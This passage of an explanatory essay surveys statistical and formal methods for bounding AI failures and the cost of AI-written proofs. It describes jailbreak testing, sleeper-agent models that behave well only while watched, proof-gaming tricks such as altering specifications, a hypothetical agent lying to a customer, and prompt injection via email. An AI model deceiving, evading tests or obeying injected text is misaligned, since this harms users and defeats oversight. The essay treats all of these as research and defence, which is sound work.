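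Wadhwa and colleagues ran BEAVER on five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They checked for private email addresses, insecure C or C++ code and toxic text, using 300 prompts for each. Code and toxicity prompts took about two minutes each on average, and a batch of 300 took under 25 minutes on one H100 GPU, or on two GPUs for the largest model. They called a prompt risky if the model provably passed less than 90% of the time, and safe if it provably passed at least 90% of the time. For toxicity, 279 prompts were risky for Llama-3.3-70B and one was safe. Ordinary sampling with the same budget could prove only 34 of them risky.

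The method is much better at proving a model unsafe than proving it safe. The best toxicity result was for Qwen3-4B, which was proved safe on 142 of 300 prompts, with "safe" allowing up to one failure in ten. For that model, the upper and lower bounds were 22 percentage points apart on average because many unlikely responses remained unexplored. Proving a failure rate below one in a million would require exploring responses that account for all but a millionth of the probability, and the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length. The responses in these tests had at most 32 tokens, roughly two sentences.

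BEAVER also raises doubts about judging a model by its written reasoning. Wadhwa and colleagues looked at cases in two reasoning models where the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check. The final answer was still provably risky in 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for the other.

For whole conversations, researchers have so far relied on sampling. In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) introduced C3LLM, which bounds the probability that a model gives a catastrophic answer at some point in a random conversation. They took 68 harmful goals in chemistry, biology and cybercrime, and wrote 100 related but milder questions for each. They linked similar questions into a network, in which each conversation is a route. For each goal, they sampled 50 conversations with each of four ways of choosing the route, for a total of 13,600 per model.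 Another model, GPT-4o, judged the answers.

For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, with jailbreaks mixed into random questions, the median 95% interval ran from 72% to 94%. Amazon's Nova Premier did best, with an interval from 0 to 7.1%. This is the best score the method can give, because it corresponds to no catastrophic answers in 50 conversations. Fifty conversations are enough to expose a dangerous model but too few to show that a model is safe enough for millions of users.

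Lumos (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) is a programming language for describing a distribution of prompts, sampling from it and computing bounds from the samples. In one test, a vision-language model was shown simulated road scenes and asked whether a right turn was possible, which it always was. With 200 scenes for each kind of weather, Qwen2-VL-7B's probability of answering correctly was between 78% and 88% at noon in clear weather, and between 3% and 10% in hard rain. Chaudhary and colleagues call this a critical safety failure, though the wrong answer here is the cautious one. In a braking test, the same model did better in the rain.

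Chaudhary and colleagues also used Lumos to run BEAVER on 50 prompts for each of ten privacy specifications, all with jailbreak instructions. On average, Qwen-3 4B's probability of not leaking an address was between 52% and 76%, so it would leak one at least 24% of the time. When they instead sampled one ordinary response to each prompt, the interval was 94% to 99%. BEAVER's interval covers everything the model could write when it picks tokens according to its raw probabilities, while the higher interval applies only to the default sampling settings. Anyone who can change those settings can make the model use its raw probabilities instead.

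### When the inputs change

The weather result is a mild case of a general problem. If the failure rate in testing is at most ε, and no input is more than r times as likely in use as in testing, then the failure rate in use is at most rε. If r is 1,000, a limit of one in a million weakens to one in 1,000. When the fraudster keeps sending the one message that works, r is so large that the bound is useless.

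One response is to include attackers in the tested distribution, as all three tools do. The result then depends heavily on which attackers the tester thought of. For Claude Sonnet 4 on cybercrime, Wang and colleagues found a median interval of 3% to 21% when the questions were random with some jailbreaks. The interval rose to 20% to 47% when each question depended on whether the model had refused the last one. DeepSeek-R1, however, was most vulnerable to the random questions with jailbreaks. No single distribution was worst for every model, and future attackers can choose others.

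A model that behaves differently when it detects signs of a test causes the same problem without an attacker. If some cue appears only in real use, r is infinite, and three million clean trials guarantee nothing about what the model does when the cue appears. Moon and Varshney cite experiments with "sleeper agents", models that kept a hidden bad behaviour through standard safety training by distinguishing training from deployment. For this reason, among others, they rank guarantees about a distribution below those that hold for every action a model could take. The shop could avoid the problem by sampling from its real traffic, where there is no difference for the model to detect. That is sensible for refunds, but the shop would find failures only after they had happened, which is too late if one failure is a catastrophe.

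Failures may also share a cause. The expected 1,000 failures in a billion uses might occur one at a time over a year, or all in one afternoon after somebody publishes a jailbreak. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent with a one-in-1,000 chance of completing each of two steps towards something dangerous. If the chances are independent, the agent completes both steps in two attempts once in a million times. If one hidden factor decides both, such as whether the user has a working jailbreak, it completes them once in 1,000 times. Testing each step separately would give the same results in both cases.

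Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues' main result concerns repeated attempts. Evaluators often split a dangerous task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state at each one. If the agent fails all ten runs at each of four milestones, evaluators can be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the whole task stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, provided every failure sends it back to the beginning. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same limit holds for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that the agent's chance of success at each step is never higher in real use than in the test, whatever has happened before. The researchers acknowledge that their audit does not test this assumption.

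Risk accumulates similarly over long conversations. The simplest bound multiplies the probabilities for each turn, so a model with a 99% guarantee on every turn has only a 61% guarantee over 50 turns. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) tries to improve on this bound because it weakens exponentially with the number of turns.

### Estimating rare failures from the weights

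The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, wants to estimate failure rates by analysing a network's weights instead of waiting for failures to appear in a sample. It uses heuristic arguments, which Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out in 2022. A heuristic estimator takes a mathematical quantity and a list of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. Unless some argument connects two quantities X and Y, it estimates the average of their product as the product of their averages, or E[XY] = E[X]E[Y]. This default is called the presumption of independence.

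Suppose the refund network overpays only when it both misreads a number and ignores the limit, and each error occurs in one message in 1,000. From those two rates alone, a proof can show only that both errors occur together in at most one message in 1,000, because they might always occur together. A heuristic estimate assumes by default that the errors are independent, which gives one in a million. If someone then notices that the same odd formatting causes both errors, the estimate rises. A heuristic estimate is easier to produce than a proof but can be wrong, and the independence assumption is the one that failed for the agent with a hidden factor. The hope is that a thorough study of the weights would reveal such common causes.

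In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested ways of estimating probabilities too small for ordinary sampling, in language models with one to four layers. Extrapolating from the models' internal values beat ordinary sampling. Importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare output and then corrects for the bias this introduces, did better still. Both methods give estimates, not guaranteed limits, and need a formal description of the input distribution. They could still help when inputs change, because a failure rate of one in a billion is low enough to tolerate a large r.

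ARC's methods are far from working on frontier models. By late 2025, ARC had adopted the narrower goal of estimating a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of compute. In early 2026, it published a collection of trained networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters as open challenges for anyone trying to explain how they work.

### Bounding harm across theories

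Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different approach in 2024. Instead of certifying an AI system in advance, a separate program would estimate the risk of each action just before the system takes it, and block the action if the risk might be too high. The program considers many theories of how the world works, each with a probability given the evidence so far. In this example, the theories concern a customer who wants a refund:

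| Theory | Probability given the evidence | Chance of harm if the shop pays | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest customer | 0.90 | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| Occasional cheat | 0.09 | 30% | 0.027 |
| Professional fraudster | 0.01 | 100% | 0.01 |

The average chance of harm, weighted by probability, is the sum of the products, or 3.8%. Bengio and colleagues' rule is more cautious. It selects the theory with the largest product, here the occasional cheat, and uses that theory's 30% as the bound. Writing P for a theory's probability and h for its chance of harm:

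```
if   P(true theory) >= P(selected theory)
then h(true theory) <= h(selected theory)
```

This follows because the selected theory has the largest product P × h. If the true theory's P is at least as large as the selected theory's, its h cannot be larger. The bound fails if the customer is a professional fraudster, because that theory is still less probable than the selected one.

If observations are independent and the true theory is among the candidates, the probability of the true theory approaches 1 as evidence accumulates, so the condition eventually holds. This may take a long time, and the shop has no direct way to tell when it has happened.

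A second bound does not require independent observations, so it can apply to a changing world. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability never falls below δ times its prior, the probability it had before any evidence. The chance of harm is then at most the largest product divided by that minimum. If δ is 0.05 and the prior is 0.1, the bound in the example is 0.027/0.005, or 5.4, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. To get the bound down to 1%, every product in the table would have to be below 0.00005, and that limit would block almost any action that could plausibly cause harm.

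Bengio and colleagues tested these rules in a small simulated gambling game where some choices cause an explosion. A real guardrail would need to search an enormous space of theories and approximate their probabilities with a neural network. The bounds do not cover that network's errors. In 2025 Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop AI of this kind.

This approach handles changing inputs better than a fixed sample does, because it assesses each action in context. But it can only weigh the theories it includes. If none of them describes an AI that behaves well only while watched, the guardrail can't account for that possibility, however much evidence it receives.

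## The cost of verified software, before and after AI-written proofs

The software around a neural network is usually easier to verify than the network's weights, because a proof can follow the programmer's reasoning. The proof for the payout routine took a few sentences, but verifying an operating-system kernel took specialists many years. The best records of that effort come from the seL4 project.

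### What seL4 cost

The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C. The proof that this code meets its specification has about 165,000 lines in the proof assistant Isabelle, according to Donaldson. That is about 19 lines of proof for every line of code.

The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel: a specification of what each operation should do, a more detailed design that fixes the data structures and algorithms, and the C code. A tool translated the design from a prototype in the programming language Haskell. The team proved that the design does only what the specification allows, and that the C code does only what the design allows. The C code therefore does only what the specification allows.

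The project's own accounts appear in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (2014):

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Writing the specification and setting up the design for proof | 0.5 |
| Proving that the design meets the specification | 8 |
| Proving that the C code matches the design | 3 |
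| Later: proofs of security properties | 4.1 |
| Later: checking the compiled program against the C code | 2 |
| Later: a model of which components hold which access rights, with proof | 2 |
| Later: proving a faster route for common messages | 0.4 |

The original seL4 kernel and its proof took 22.7 person-years and cost $362 per line of code, or a little over $3 million. Later work brought the total to about 31 person-years. The team expected a similar second kernel to take about 8 person-years and cost $127 per line, because the team could reuse its tools and experience. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, gives rounder figures of about 25 person-years for the original work and less than 10 to repeat it.

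Whether seL4 was expensive depends on the alternative. By a standard cost model, a kernel of the same size with no special assurance would take about 4 person-years. In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues concluded that verification cost about five times as much as good ordinary engineering. But an industry rule of thumb for security certification at the second-highest level was $1,000 per line of code, and that level requires less than seL4's proof provides. A proof was therefore good value for a company that already had to pay for such certification, and hard to justify for almost anyone else.

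Stating and proving invariants took more than six person-years, or 80% of the work of connecting the design to the specification. An invariant is a fact that is true before and after every operation, such as "`paid` is no larger than `LIMIT`" in the payout routine.

### Why larger systems cost disproportionately more

Other projects had similar proportions of proof to code. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the compiled program behaves as its source code specifies. Donaldson reports that about 6,000 of its 42,000 lines are the compiler, about 4,000 define the languages involved, and 32,000 are the proof. *PROMISE* (Ahn, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) reports that CertiKOS, another verified kernel, has nearly 200,000 lines of proof for fewer than 7,000 lines of code.

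These ratios also get worse as systems grow. An empirical study of the seL4 proofs and the largest software proofs in a public Isabelle archive suggests that proof length grows with the square of the size of the statement being proved, so a statement twice as large would need about four times as much proof. A likely reason is that the parts of a system interact. The proof may have to show, for each pair of features, that one never breaks an invariant of the other, and going from 10 features to 20 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190.

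If the pattern holds, dividing a system into two independent halves would halve the total proof, which is a strong reason to verify small components and keep them separate. But real components are seldom fully independent, and members of the seL4 team found that the interfaces between proof tasks were rarely small or stable.

Proofs also have to be updated when the code changes. When the seL4 developers added a feature for granting a program the right to reply to a message, updating the existing proofs took about a person-year. Small local optimisations that took a day to write took two or three days to verify. Occasionally the proofs made a change simpler. In one case, the proved invariants let the developers replace a patch of about 20 lines with a single line.

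Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis anticipated the maintenance problem in 1979. They argued that somebody might spend two or three years verifying an important program if it were going to stay the same, but that real programs change, and nothing suggests that the second proof will be easier than the first. For most commercial software, this was a stronger objection than the initial price, because a team that releases new code every week cannot wait months for each proof.

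### Why an untrusted AI can write the proofs

Finding a proof takes far more work than checking one, and AI has taken over much of the finding. Suppose the shop wants to verify a loop that handles a whole day of refunds:

```
paid = 0
for each request:
    paid = paid + payout(paid, request)
```

The list of requests can have any length, so a verifier cannot check every case. It needs an invariant, a condition that is true before the loop starts and that each pass preserves. An AI might first suggest `paid < LIMIT`. This is true at the start, but a request for exactly the remaining amount makes `paid` equal to `LIMIT`, so the verifier rejects the suggestion. The AI might then try `paid >= 0`, which the verifier accepts but which does not imply that the shop stays within its limit. The third suggestion, `paid <= LIMIT`, is true at the start, and the payout proof shows that each pass preserves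 it. It also implies that the shop stays within its limit.

The only harm from the two bad guesses was a little wasted computing time. The same is true of bad guesses in a 100,000-line proof, because the proof assistant's kernel rejects any step that does not follow. The physicist Max Tegmark compares finding a proof to finding a needle in a haystack, which is much harder than confirming that something is a needle. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) says 300 lines of Python are enough for a proof checker.

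A checker protects people only if the AI cannot change what it has to prove. Otherwise, a model can mark a step as "to be done later", add a false assumption from which anything follows, or replace the postcondition with one that is always true. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) reject solutions that contain such tricks and do not let the model edit the specification. They also expected models to open a comment in one part of a file and close it in another, so that the specification in between is commented out, but they found no model doing this.

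EasyProver, a system from Amazon Web Services (AWS), has similar protections. It fixes the statement to be proved, lets the AI write only the proof, and then runs a separate program to check that the proof uses no unapproved assumptions. These precautions are cheap and don't require anyone to judge the AI's motives.

### Which problems of scale AI eases

Donaldson gives four reasons why formal methods had so little practical effect for so long. Proofs were too large, automatic algorithms ran into mathematical limits, tools could not handle real programming languages, and few organisations could assemble a team with the right skills. He thinks AI helps a great deal with the proofs, the tools and the teams, but is less sure that it makes a fundamental difference to the algorithms.

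Donaldson dates the change in proof writing to the frontier models of late 2025. With no previous experience of Lean, he used one of them, Claude Opus 4.5, to prove a sizeable result connecting random data generation to the languages that Turing machines accept. He says researchers now routinely formalise results in Lean or Rocq that only a few specialist groups would have attempted some years ago.

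The algorithmic problem affects tools meant to verify a program with little or no human help. Many of them explore the states a system can be in, and each added component multiplies the number of states. Twenty components with ten states each have 10²⁰ combinations. Researchers have found ways to skip or merge states, but no language model can reduce their number.

AI can still make such tools less frustrating to use. In languages like Dafny, a programmer writes annotations such as invariants, and an automatic solver tries to use them to prove that the code meets its specification. The solver relies on heuristics, so renaming a variable can make a working proof fail or time out. AWS has used Dafny heavily and calls this instability one obstacle to wider adoption. Engineers on its verified authorisation system reported that the problem grew with the code until it delayed releases. Donaldson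 suggests that an AI agent could watch for such failures and adjust the annotations and solver settings until the proof works again.

The tool problem is mostly dull engineering. Real code has macros, inline assembly and complicated build systems, and academics get little credit for handling them. Coding agents can now do this work quickly, at least for prototypes. Donaldson considers it an open question whether they can also build tools that last.

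AI help lowers the expertise each team member needs. It may also make verification compatible with frequent releases, if AI can repair proofs after each change as well as growing evidence suggests. DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis's objection would then be much weaker. However, Donaldson does not expect AI to produce more deep experts. His hunch is that people who ask an AI every time they are stuck will learn less in the long run. The savings also depend on access to the best models, and the computing costs are high.

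Donaldson is funded to pursue this research and presents his article as a personal account. The benchmark results give more direct evidence about proofs.

### Benchmark results since 2025

Bursuc, Tegmark and colleagues call it "vericoding" when a person supplies a formal specification and an AI writes both the program and the proof. Their September 2025 benchmark has 12,504 specifications in three languages. They tested nine models on more than 2,000 tasks per language. For most tasks, each model had five attempts and received the error messages after each failure.

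| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Rust, with the verifier Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The right-hand column contains the figures that people usually quote, but a developer with one model should look at the other column.

Some of the gap between languages comes from what a proof has to cover. Dafny's integers have no size limit, so the overflow that cost the shop $43 million cannot happen there, but a Verus proof about Rust code has to rule it out. Lean automates less of the proof work, and the models had probably seen more Lean written for mathematics than for program verification. *AlgoVeri*, a benchmark that poses the same 77 classical algorithms in all three languages, confirms the order. Gemini-3 Flash solved 40.3% of the problems in Dafny, 24.7% in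 Verus and 7.8% in Lean.

The tasks vary in quality and are small, with solutions usually under 100 lines. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and a further 15% were poor translations from another language. In roughly a quarter of these solutions, the model had proved something different from what the original problem required.

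By May 2026, models had almost solved part of the Lean benchmark. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reran 423 of the better-quality tasks. With the original procedure and no separate reasoning step, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6%, barely more than GPT-5 solved on the same tasks in 2025. The researcher then let GPT-5.4 reason, search a library of known results and refer to its earlier attempts. With these changes, it solved 60.3% with up to ten calls to the model and 95.0% with up to fifty.

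GPT-5.4 was a mid-tier model at the time. The ten-call run cost about 15 cents per task at list prices, excluding any charge for reusing text the model had already processed. The fifty-call run used about twice as many tokens. Since the same model went from 24.6% to 95.0%, the 2025 figures probably understated what models could already do with better support. But a more elaborate setup, in which one copy of GPT-5.4 directed several others to try different approaches, solved only 67.8% with the same number of calls.

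*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) reports that EasyProver, which uses Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 without extra training, settled all 189 tasks in the Lean benchmark VERINA, all 77 AlgoVeri tasks and 597 of 600 tasks from industrial code. A task is settled when the prover proves the program either correct or wrong. When VERINA came out in 2025, the best first-attempt result was 4.9%, and earlier provers had reached at most 3% on the industrial tasks. These tasks are easier than vericoding because they supply the program.

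Ganguly and colleagues then built a harder test, because the old tests no longer distinguished good provers from excellent ones. An AI wrote Rust solutions to competitive programming problems, a tool translated them into Lean, and another AI wrote statements to prove about them. EasyProver proved 52.7% of 2,000 statements, with 30 minutes for each. The rate was 84.1% for statements about edge cases but only 31.0% for explicit contracts.

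These programs are still short, but they are harder because the proofs have to deal with fixed-size numbers, loops and changing memory as they occur in real code. Some of the unproved statements may also be false.

### AI on real systems

Ahn and colleagues count more than 100,000 lemmas and theorems in the seL4 proofs, many of which depend on long chains of others in different files, a difficulty of large projects that small benchmarks leave out. Earlier studies of AI on seL4 and on a verified file system often found success rates below 30% for lemmas of medium difficulty. Ahn and colleagues raised the rate by up to 26 percentage points by retrieving fragments of old proofs with similar steps. But the models they tested included GPT-3.5-Turbo and a small open-weight model, both of them years behind the frontier in 2026. Their results support the retrieval method but are a poor guide to what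 current models can do with seL4.

Newer tests on Rust are more encouraging. The best result on *VeruSAGE*, a benchmark of 849 proof tasks from eight open-source projects, was above 80%. *SeVerus* (2026) organises 10,095 tasks from six real projects into 819 sequences. Agents succeeded less often and spent more when they were given less of the surrounding proof. With a budget of $5 per attempt, the best set-up solved the final task in 52 of 60 sampled sequences, but it reliably solved only 35% of the tasks in those sequences. Failures were concentrated in the longer sequences.

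At these prices a failed attempt matters little, because one can try again. If an attempt costs $5 and succeeds one time in four, a proof costs $20 on average, which is less than an hour of an engineer's time would cost. This calculation doesn't apply to tasks the AI never solves, and a single missing lemma can leave the main theorem unproved. Proving 90% of the lemmas doesn't mean the AI has done 90% of the work, because the rest may need a new idea, or a change to a definition that forces repairs throughout the project.

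Several teams are applying verification to software that many people depend on. Tegmark's group is verifying the messaging app Signal. Donaldson and colleagues at Imperial College London and EPFL, a Swiss university, have started Keystone, a project funded by the UK research agency ARIA to build verified software for serving language models. Such software receives users' prompts, runs the model on shared hardware and returns the answers.

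Serving software is a good target partly because its specification is unusually clean. A language model's next-token probabilities are a fixed mathematical function of its weights and the preceding text, and the software should compute that function. To do this quickly, it processes many users' prompts together, reuses work on prompts that begin alike, and moves intermediate results around in memory. A mistake in any of these steps could let one customer's text reach another, or let one customer bring the service down for everyone. Keystone aims to prove that the fast software gives the same results as the mathematical function.

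The project is too new to have results. Its specification will also need a limit on rounding error. Even complete success would not guarantee anything about what the model writes, so a perfectly verified server would still deliver a harmful answer if the weights produced one.

### One expert and five weeks

The case study *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, August 2026) gives the most detailed account of what AI-written proofs cost in practice. Jason Hickey, who worked on proof systems as an academic for about fifteen years and helped build one called MetaPRL, describes directing five Claude agents on ordinary consumer subscriptions. In five weeks, the agents produced a large body of formal mathematics, a verified compiler, a small program for running several tasks at once, and a processor design that Hickey submitted for manufacture. Hickey did not review any proofs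 or write any of the hardware code.

The mathematics took more than 320,000 lines of Lean. The systems work took seven days. The compiler and its proofs have about 5,000 lines, and the task-running program and its applications have about 11,000. For comparison, the seL4 team produced roughly 200,000 lines in 20.5 person-years, or about 10,000 lines per person-year. Line counts overstate the AI's advantage, because a longer proof is not necessarily better and seL4 is a more demanding target, but the gap is too wide for these two factors to explain all of it.

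The phrase "from application to silicon" also needs qualification. Of the logic cells in the submitted chip, 12.9% came from circuits that a verified program generated and 61.9% from hardware code that the agents wrote directly. Automatic equivalence checks, rather than Lean proofs, connect some of the stages. Hickey states all this openly. No physical chip existed when the paper appeared, and delivery was expected in May 2027.

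Hickey announced in advance how the agents' tokens would be counted, then metered the last 4.86 days of the project. During that time, the agents produced 28.07 million output tokens and added 56,951 lines of Lean. Hickey reports 376 tokens per line, but these totals give about 490. The metering began after the agents had proved all the headline theorems, so neither figure includes the tokens used to prove them. The records also can't be used to calculate a dollar cost per theorem, because subscriptions have no price per request.

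Hickey was engaged for 37 hours and 21 minutes of the same window, or more than seven and a half hours a day. This is a rough measure of presence, because it includes gaps of up to twenty minutes, and Hickey does not break it down by activity. The first count was over 44 hours, but an audit showed that some of the apparent typing was one agent sending instructions to others. The agents also worked for long stretches without human input. In the longest stretch that produced results, almost 21 hours, they added 12,310 lines of Lean.

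The project kept a numbered list of errors, which reached number 256 in two weeks. The errors included claims that went beyond the evidence, outdated citations and badly framed statements. No incorrect proof got into the record, but the Lean kernel guarantees this, so it is little evidence of how careful the agents were. The list is more informative because it shows where mistakes tend to occur once a machine checks the proofs.

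Hickey's main conclusion is that, at the speed AI works, verification is no longer an overhead but a requirement for getting anything done, because nobody could review so much output by hand. The project once measured how much verification added to the cost, but withdrew the figure the same day, after a second run changed the ratio by a factor of 52. One of the three runs fell within the range of 10 to 100 times that the original claim had ruled out.

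Withdrawing the number was right, but the economic conclusion now lacks its most relevant measurement. AI has made unverified code cheaper too. If the prices of ordinary code and proofs both fall by a factor of ten, verified software still costs five times as much as unverified code, and a company under competitive pressure has the same reason as before to skip the proof. Hickey would answer that unreviewed code from a fleet of agents is not a real alternative because nobody can rely on it. That argument is persuasive for a compiler, but less so for the many products whose customers already put up with bugs.

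Before 2026 it was reasonable to think that a verified compiler needed a team of specialists and several years. Hickey's project is good evidence that a small one no longer does, but a single project cannot show the typical cost. Hickey is an expert who chose both the problem and the specifications, and nobody built the same system without proofs for comparison. People who tried something similar and gave up are also less likely to have written a paper about it. Hickey does not claim that the results would carry over to other people. A better test would be to give several engineers of ordinary skill the same specification, with and without requiring a proof, and then ask them to change one feature.

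### What stays expensive

No program can determine, for every other program, whether that program will eventually stop, and most interesting questions about software with unlimited memory are at least as hard. This limit is mathematical, so no amount of intelligence can remove it. Finding proofs is also intractable in general.

The limit matters less in practice, because an engineer needs a proof about one particular program, and whoever wrote it usually had an argument for why it works. Donaldson thinks language models are good at writing proofs because it is more like programming than like solving an arbitrary hard puzzle. In vericoding, the AI can also rewrite the program to make it easier to verify if the proof gets stuck. It cannot do this with old software that must stay as it is, or with a trained network, whose weights nobody designed.

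Reading the specification will take up a growing share of the effort. The abstract specification of seL4 took about 0.3 person-years, compared with 11 for the proofs specific to the kernel. If AI cut the effort for those proofs by a factor of 100, to 0.11 person-years, the total would fall by a factor of only about 28, and the specification would account for almost three quarters of what was left. An AI can draft the specification as well, but a person then has to read the draft closely enough to notice its errors, because the proof checker cannot detect them.

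Hickey's agents restated each result in simpler terms and proved that the original implies the restatement, so the restatement may be weaker than the original theorem but never stronger. Hickey could also ask the agents about a definition or what would happen under a different assumption. This makes a statement easier to read, but somebody still has to decide whether it is the right one.

Deciding that takes conversation more than mathematics. Before work began on a component, Hickey wrote down the aim in ordinary language, had an agent look for gaps and contradictions, and then answered its questions in a recorded interview. Even the payout limit would raise many questions. Does store credit count towards the $500? Does the day end at midnight where the shop is or where the customer is? If a bank rejects a refund, does that amount become available again? An AI can list such questions in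 seconds, but only the shop can answer them, and its owner may never have thought about them.

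## Guarantees about the software that stands between an AI and the world

Once the shop has decided exactly what its limit means, it can enforce that limit on an AI whose weights nobody has analysed, because the proof, as with any gatekeeper, concerns only the software that carries out the AI's requests. This is an ordinary software proof, and AI has made such proofs much easier to write.

### A payment agent with a daily limit

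Suppose the refund network becomes an agent that can only pay customers and send them messages. A small program carries out its requests, and every payment amount is a non-negative whole number of cents.

```
LIMIT = 50000
paid  = 0
sent  = []        (today's transfers)

step(action):
    if action is Pay(customer, amount):
        if amount <= LIMIT - paid:
            paid = paid + amount
            sent = sent + [amount]
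            transfer(customer, amount)
    if action is Message(customer, text):
        deliver(customer, text)
```

At midnight the shop's clock sets `paid` to 0 and empties `sent`. The agent has no action that does this, because it could use one to exceed its daily limit.

The shop wants to prove that the day's transfers never add up to more than $500. The invariant from the payout routine, `paid <= LIMIT`, is no longer enough. If the programmer had forgotten the line that updates `paid`, the counter would stay at 0 and satisfy the invariant forever while money kept leaving the shop. The invariant has to tie the counter to the money:

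```
paid = sum(sent)   and   paid <= LIMIT
```

The proof is by induction on the number of events. Before the first event, `paid` and the sum are both 0. Now suppose the invariant holds after some number of events. The next event must be one of these:

- **A payment within the remaining limit.** `paid` and the sum both rise by `amount`, so they stay equal. The new total is at most `LIMIT`, as in the payout proof.
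- **A payment above the remaining limit.** The program does nothing.
- **A message.** The program changes neither `paid` nor `sent`.
- **Midnight.** Both totals return to 0.

The invariant therefore holds after the next event too, and so after any number of events. The argument doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its actions, so it works equally well for a careful agent, a random one, or one that a thief controls. In a verification language such as Dafny, the programmer represents the AI as a procedure with a declared output type and no code, so the verifier has to consider every value of that type.

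Suppose a customer asks about a $300 refund. The agent replies, "Your refund is on its way, so there is no need to contact your bank," but pays nothing. The customer believes the message and misses the bank's deadline for disputing the charge. The invariant still holds, because it places no condition on `text`.

The shop could prevent this lie by replacing free text with one fixed message, "We have sent you $X", and having the program deliver it only after a matching transfer to that customer. The shop could then prove that every such message is true. Narrowing the list of actions strengthens the guarantee but makes the agent less useful. In this case, the agent could no longer answer a question, explain a delay or apologise.

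### The PocketFlow proof

Moon and Varshney extend this argument to the frameworks through which AI agents act. Their theorem compares two descriptions of a framework. An abstract model specifies what a framework that obeys the policy may do, and an operational model describes what the framework does at each step. In both, a step takes an action from the AI and produces an event, such as reading a file. The theorem has two premises:

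- Whatever sequence of actions the AI chooses, the abstract model produces only events that the policy allows.
- For every step of the operational model, the abstract model has a matching step with the same action, and if the abstract step is safe, so is the operational one.

The operational model therefore obeys the policy whatever the AI does. Matching the steps of any run of the operational model one at a time gives a run of the abstract model. That abstract run is safe by the first premise, so the original run is safe by the second. The seL4 team connected its specification, design and code in much the same way.

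Applying the theorem to deployed software also requires assuming that every external effect passes through the checked interface and appears in the model. Moon and Varshney call this assumption effect exclusivity, and nobody proves it. If the agent's process has its own network connection, the theorem does not apply to anything sent over that connection.

Moon and Varshney verified PocketFlow, a deliberately tiny framework that its developer advertises as 100 lines long. The checked interface has four kinds of action. The policy has three rules: the agent may read files only inside one folder, use only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps. Dafny checked both premises for this policy, and the theorem that combines them, in six modules. It then compiled the verified code into Python. When Moon and Varshney tested the resulting program on mixtures of permitted and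 forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events. The trusted base still includes the compiler, the policy, and the code that converts the model's text into a typed action.

AI models wrote the specification and the proofs. Moon and Varshney ran their system four times on two example agents, using 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens per run. Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check each path through an agent's workflow. Both figures are low enough that a developer could repeat the proof whenever the workflow changes.

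One of these specifications contained a rule that restricted nothing. The second example agent reads documents from an approved list, but the policy template had a place to record only tool calls, not documents. When the AI writing the specification could see the agent's code, it left that record blank, so the rule that every recorded tool call must be on the approved list was true simply because there were none. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed three automatic checks meant to catch bad specifications. When the AI could not see the code, it recorded each document as a tool call, and the rule did restrict which documents the agent could read. The error is a subtler version of mistyping the payout precondition as `paid < 0`, and a person reading only the verifier's result would miss it.

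Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, non-deception and non-manipulation, because a program would have to interpret the AI's words to enforce them. They also exclude concurrency, timing, side-channel leaks and hardware faults. They hope to control actions such as sending model weights to an unapproved address, making irreversible payments, deleting files and tampering with monitoring systems. This list does not show how much of the total risk such actions account for.

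Moon and Varshney emphasise that the guarantee does not weaken as models become more capable. This is true of the theorem, which covers every possible sequence of actions, but a more capable agent could do more harm with the actions it is allowed, especially if one of them is sending free text. It would also be more likely to find any effect that the formal model leaves out. They recommend running the verified framework inside an ordinary sandbox, which limits the damage from bugs below the checked interface.

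The strength of the guarantee depends mostly on how narrow the interface is. If one of the permitted actions is "run any command", the proof rules out very little. This weakens the guarantee for coding agents, which are useful largely because they can run commands. Production frameworks also offer far more than four kinds of action, and Moon and Varshney leave larger frameworks such as LangChain to future work. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance and formal verification of security properties ninth. That order seems sensible, since a proof that software enforces the permissions is of little use unless the permissions are well chosen.

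### Tracking where data came from

A daily limit does not control whose instructions the agent follows. An agent that reads email may come across text written to look like a command and obey it, which is called prompt injection. The agent could then send $400 to the wrong person without exceeding the limit.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced in 2025, addresses this by dividing the work between two models. One model receives the user's request but none of the untrusted data, and writes a short program for the task. The other reads the untrusted data but has no tools, and can only return values such as a name or an amount. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, the interpreter can check those labels against a policy.

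Suppose the shop's owner asks the agent to pay this month's invoice from a known supplier. The program might find the email, have the second model extract the amount, and pay the supplier. Nothing in the email can add a second payment, because the program was complete before the email was opened. The email can still affect the amount, so a policy could require the owner to confirm any amount that comes from an email.

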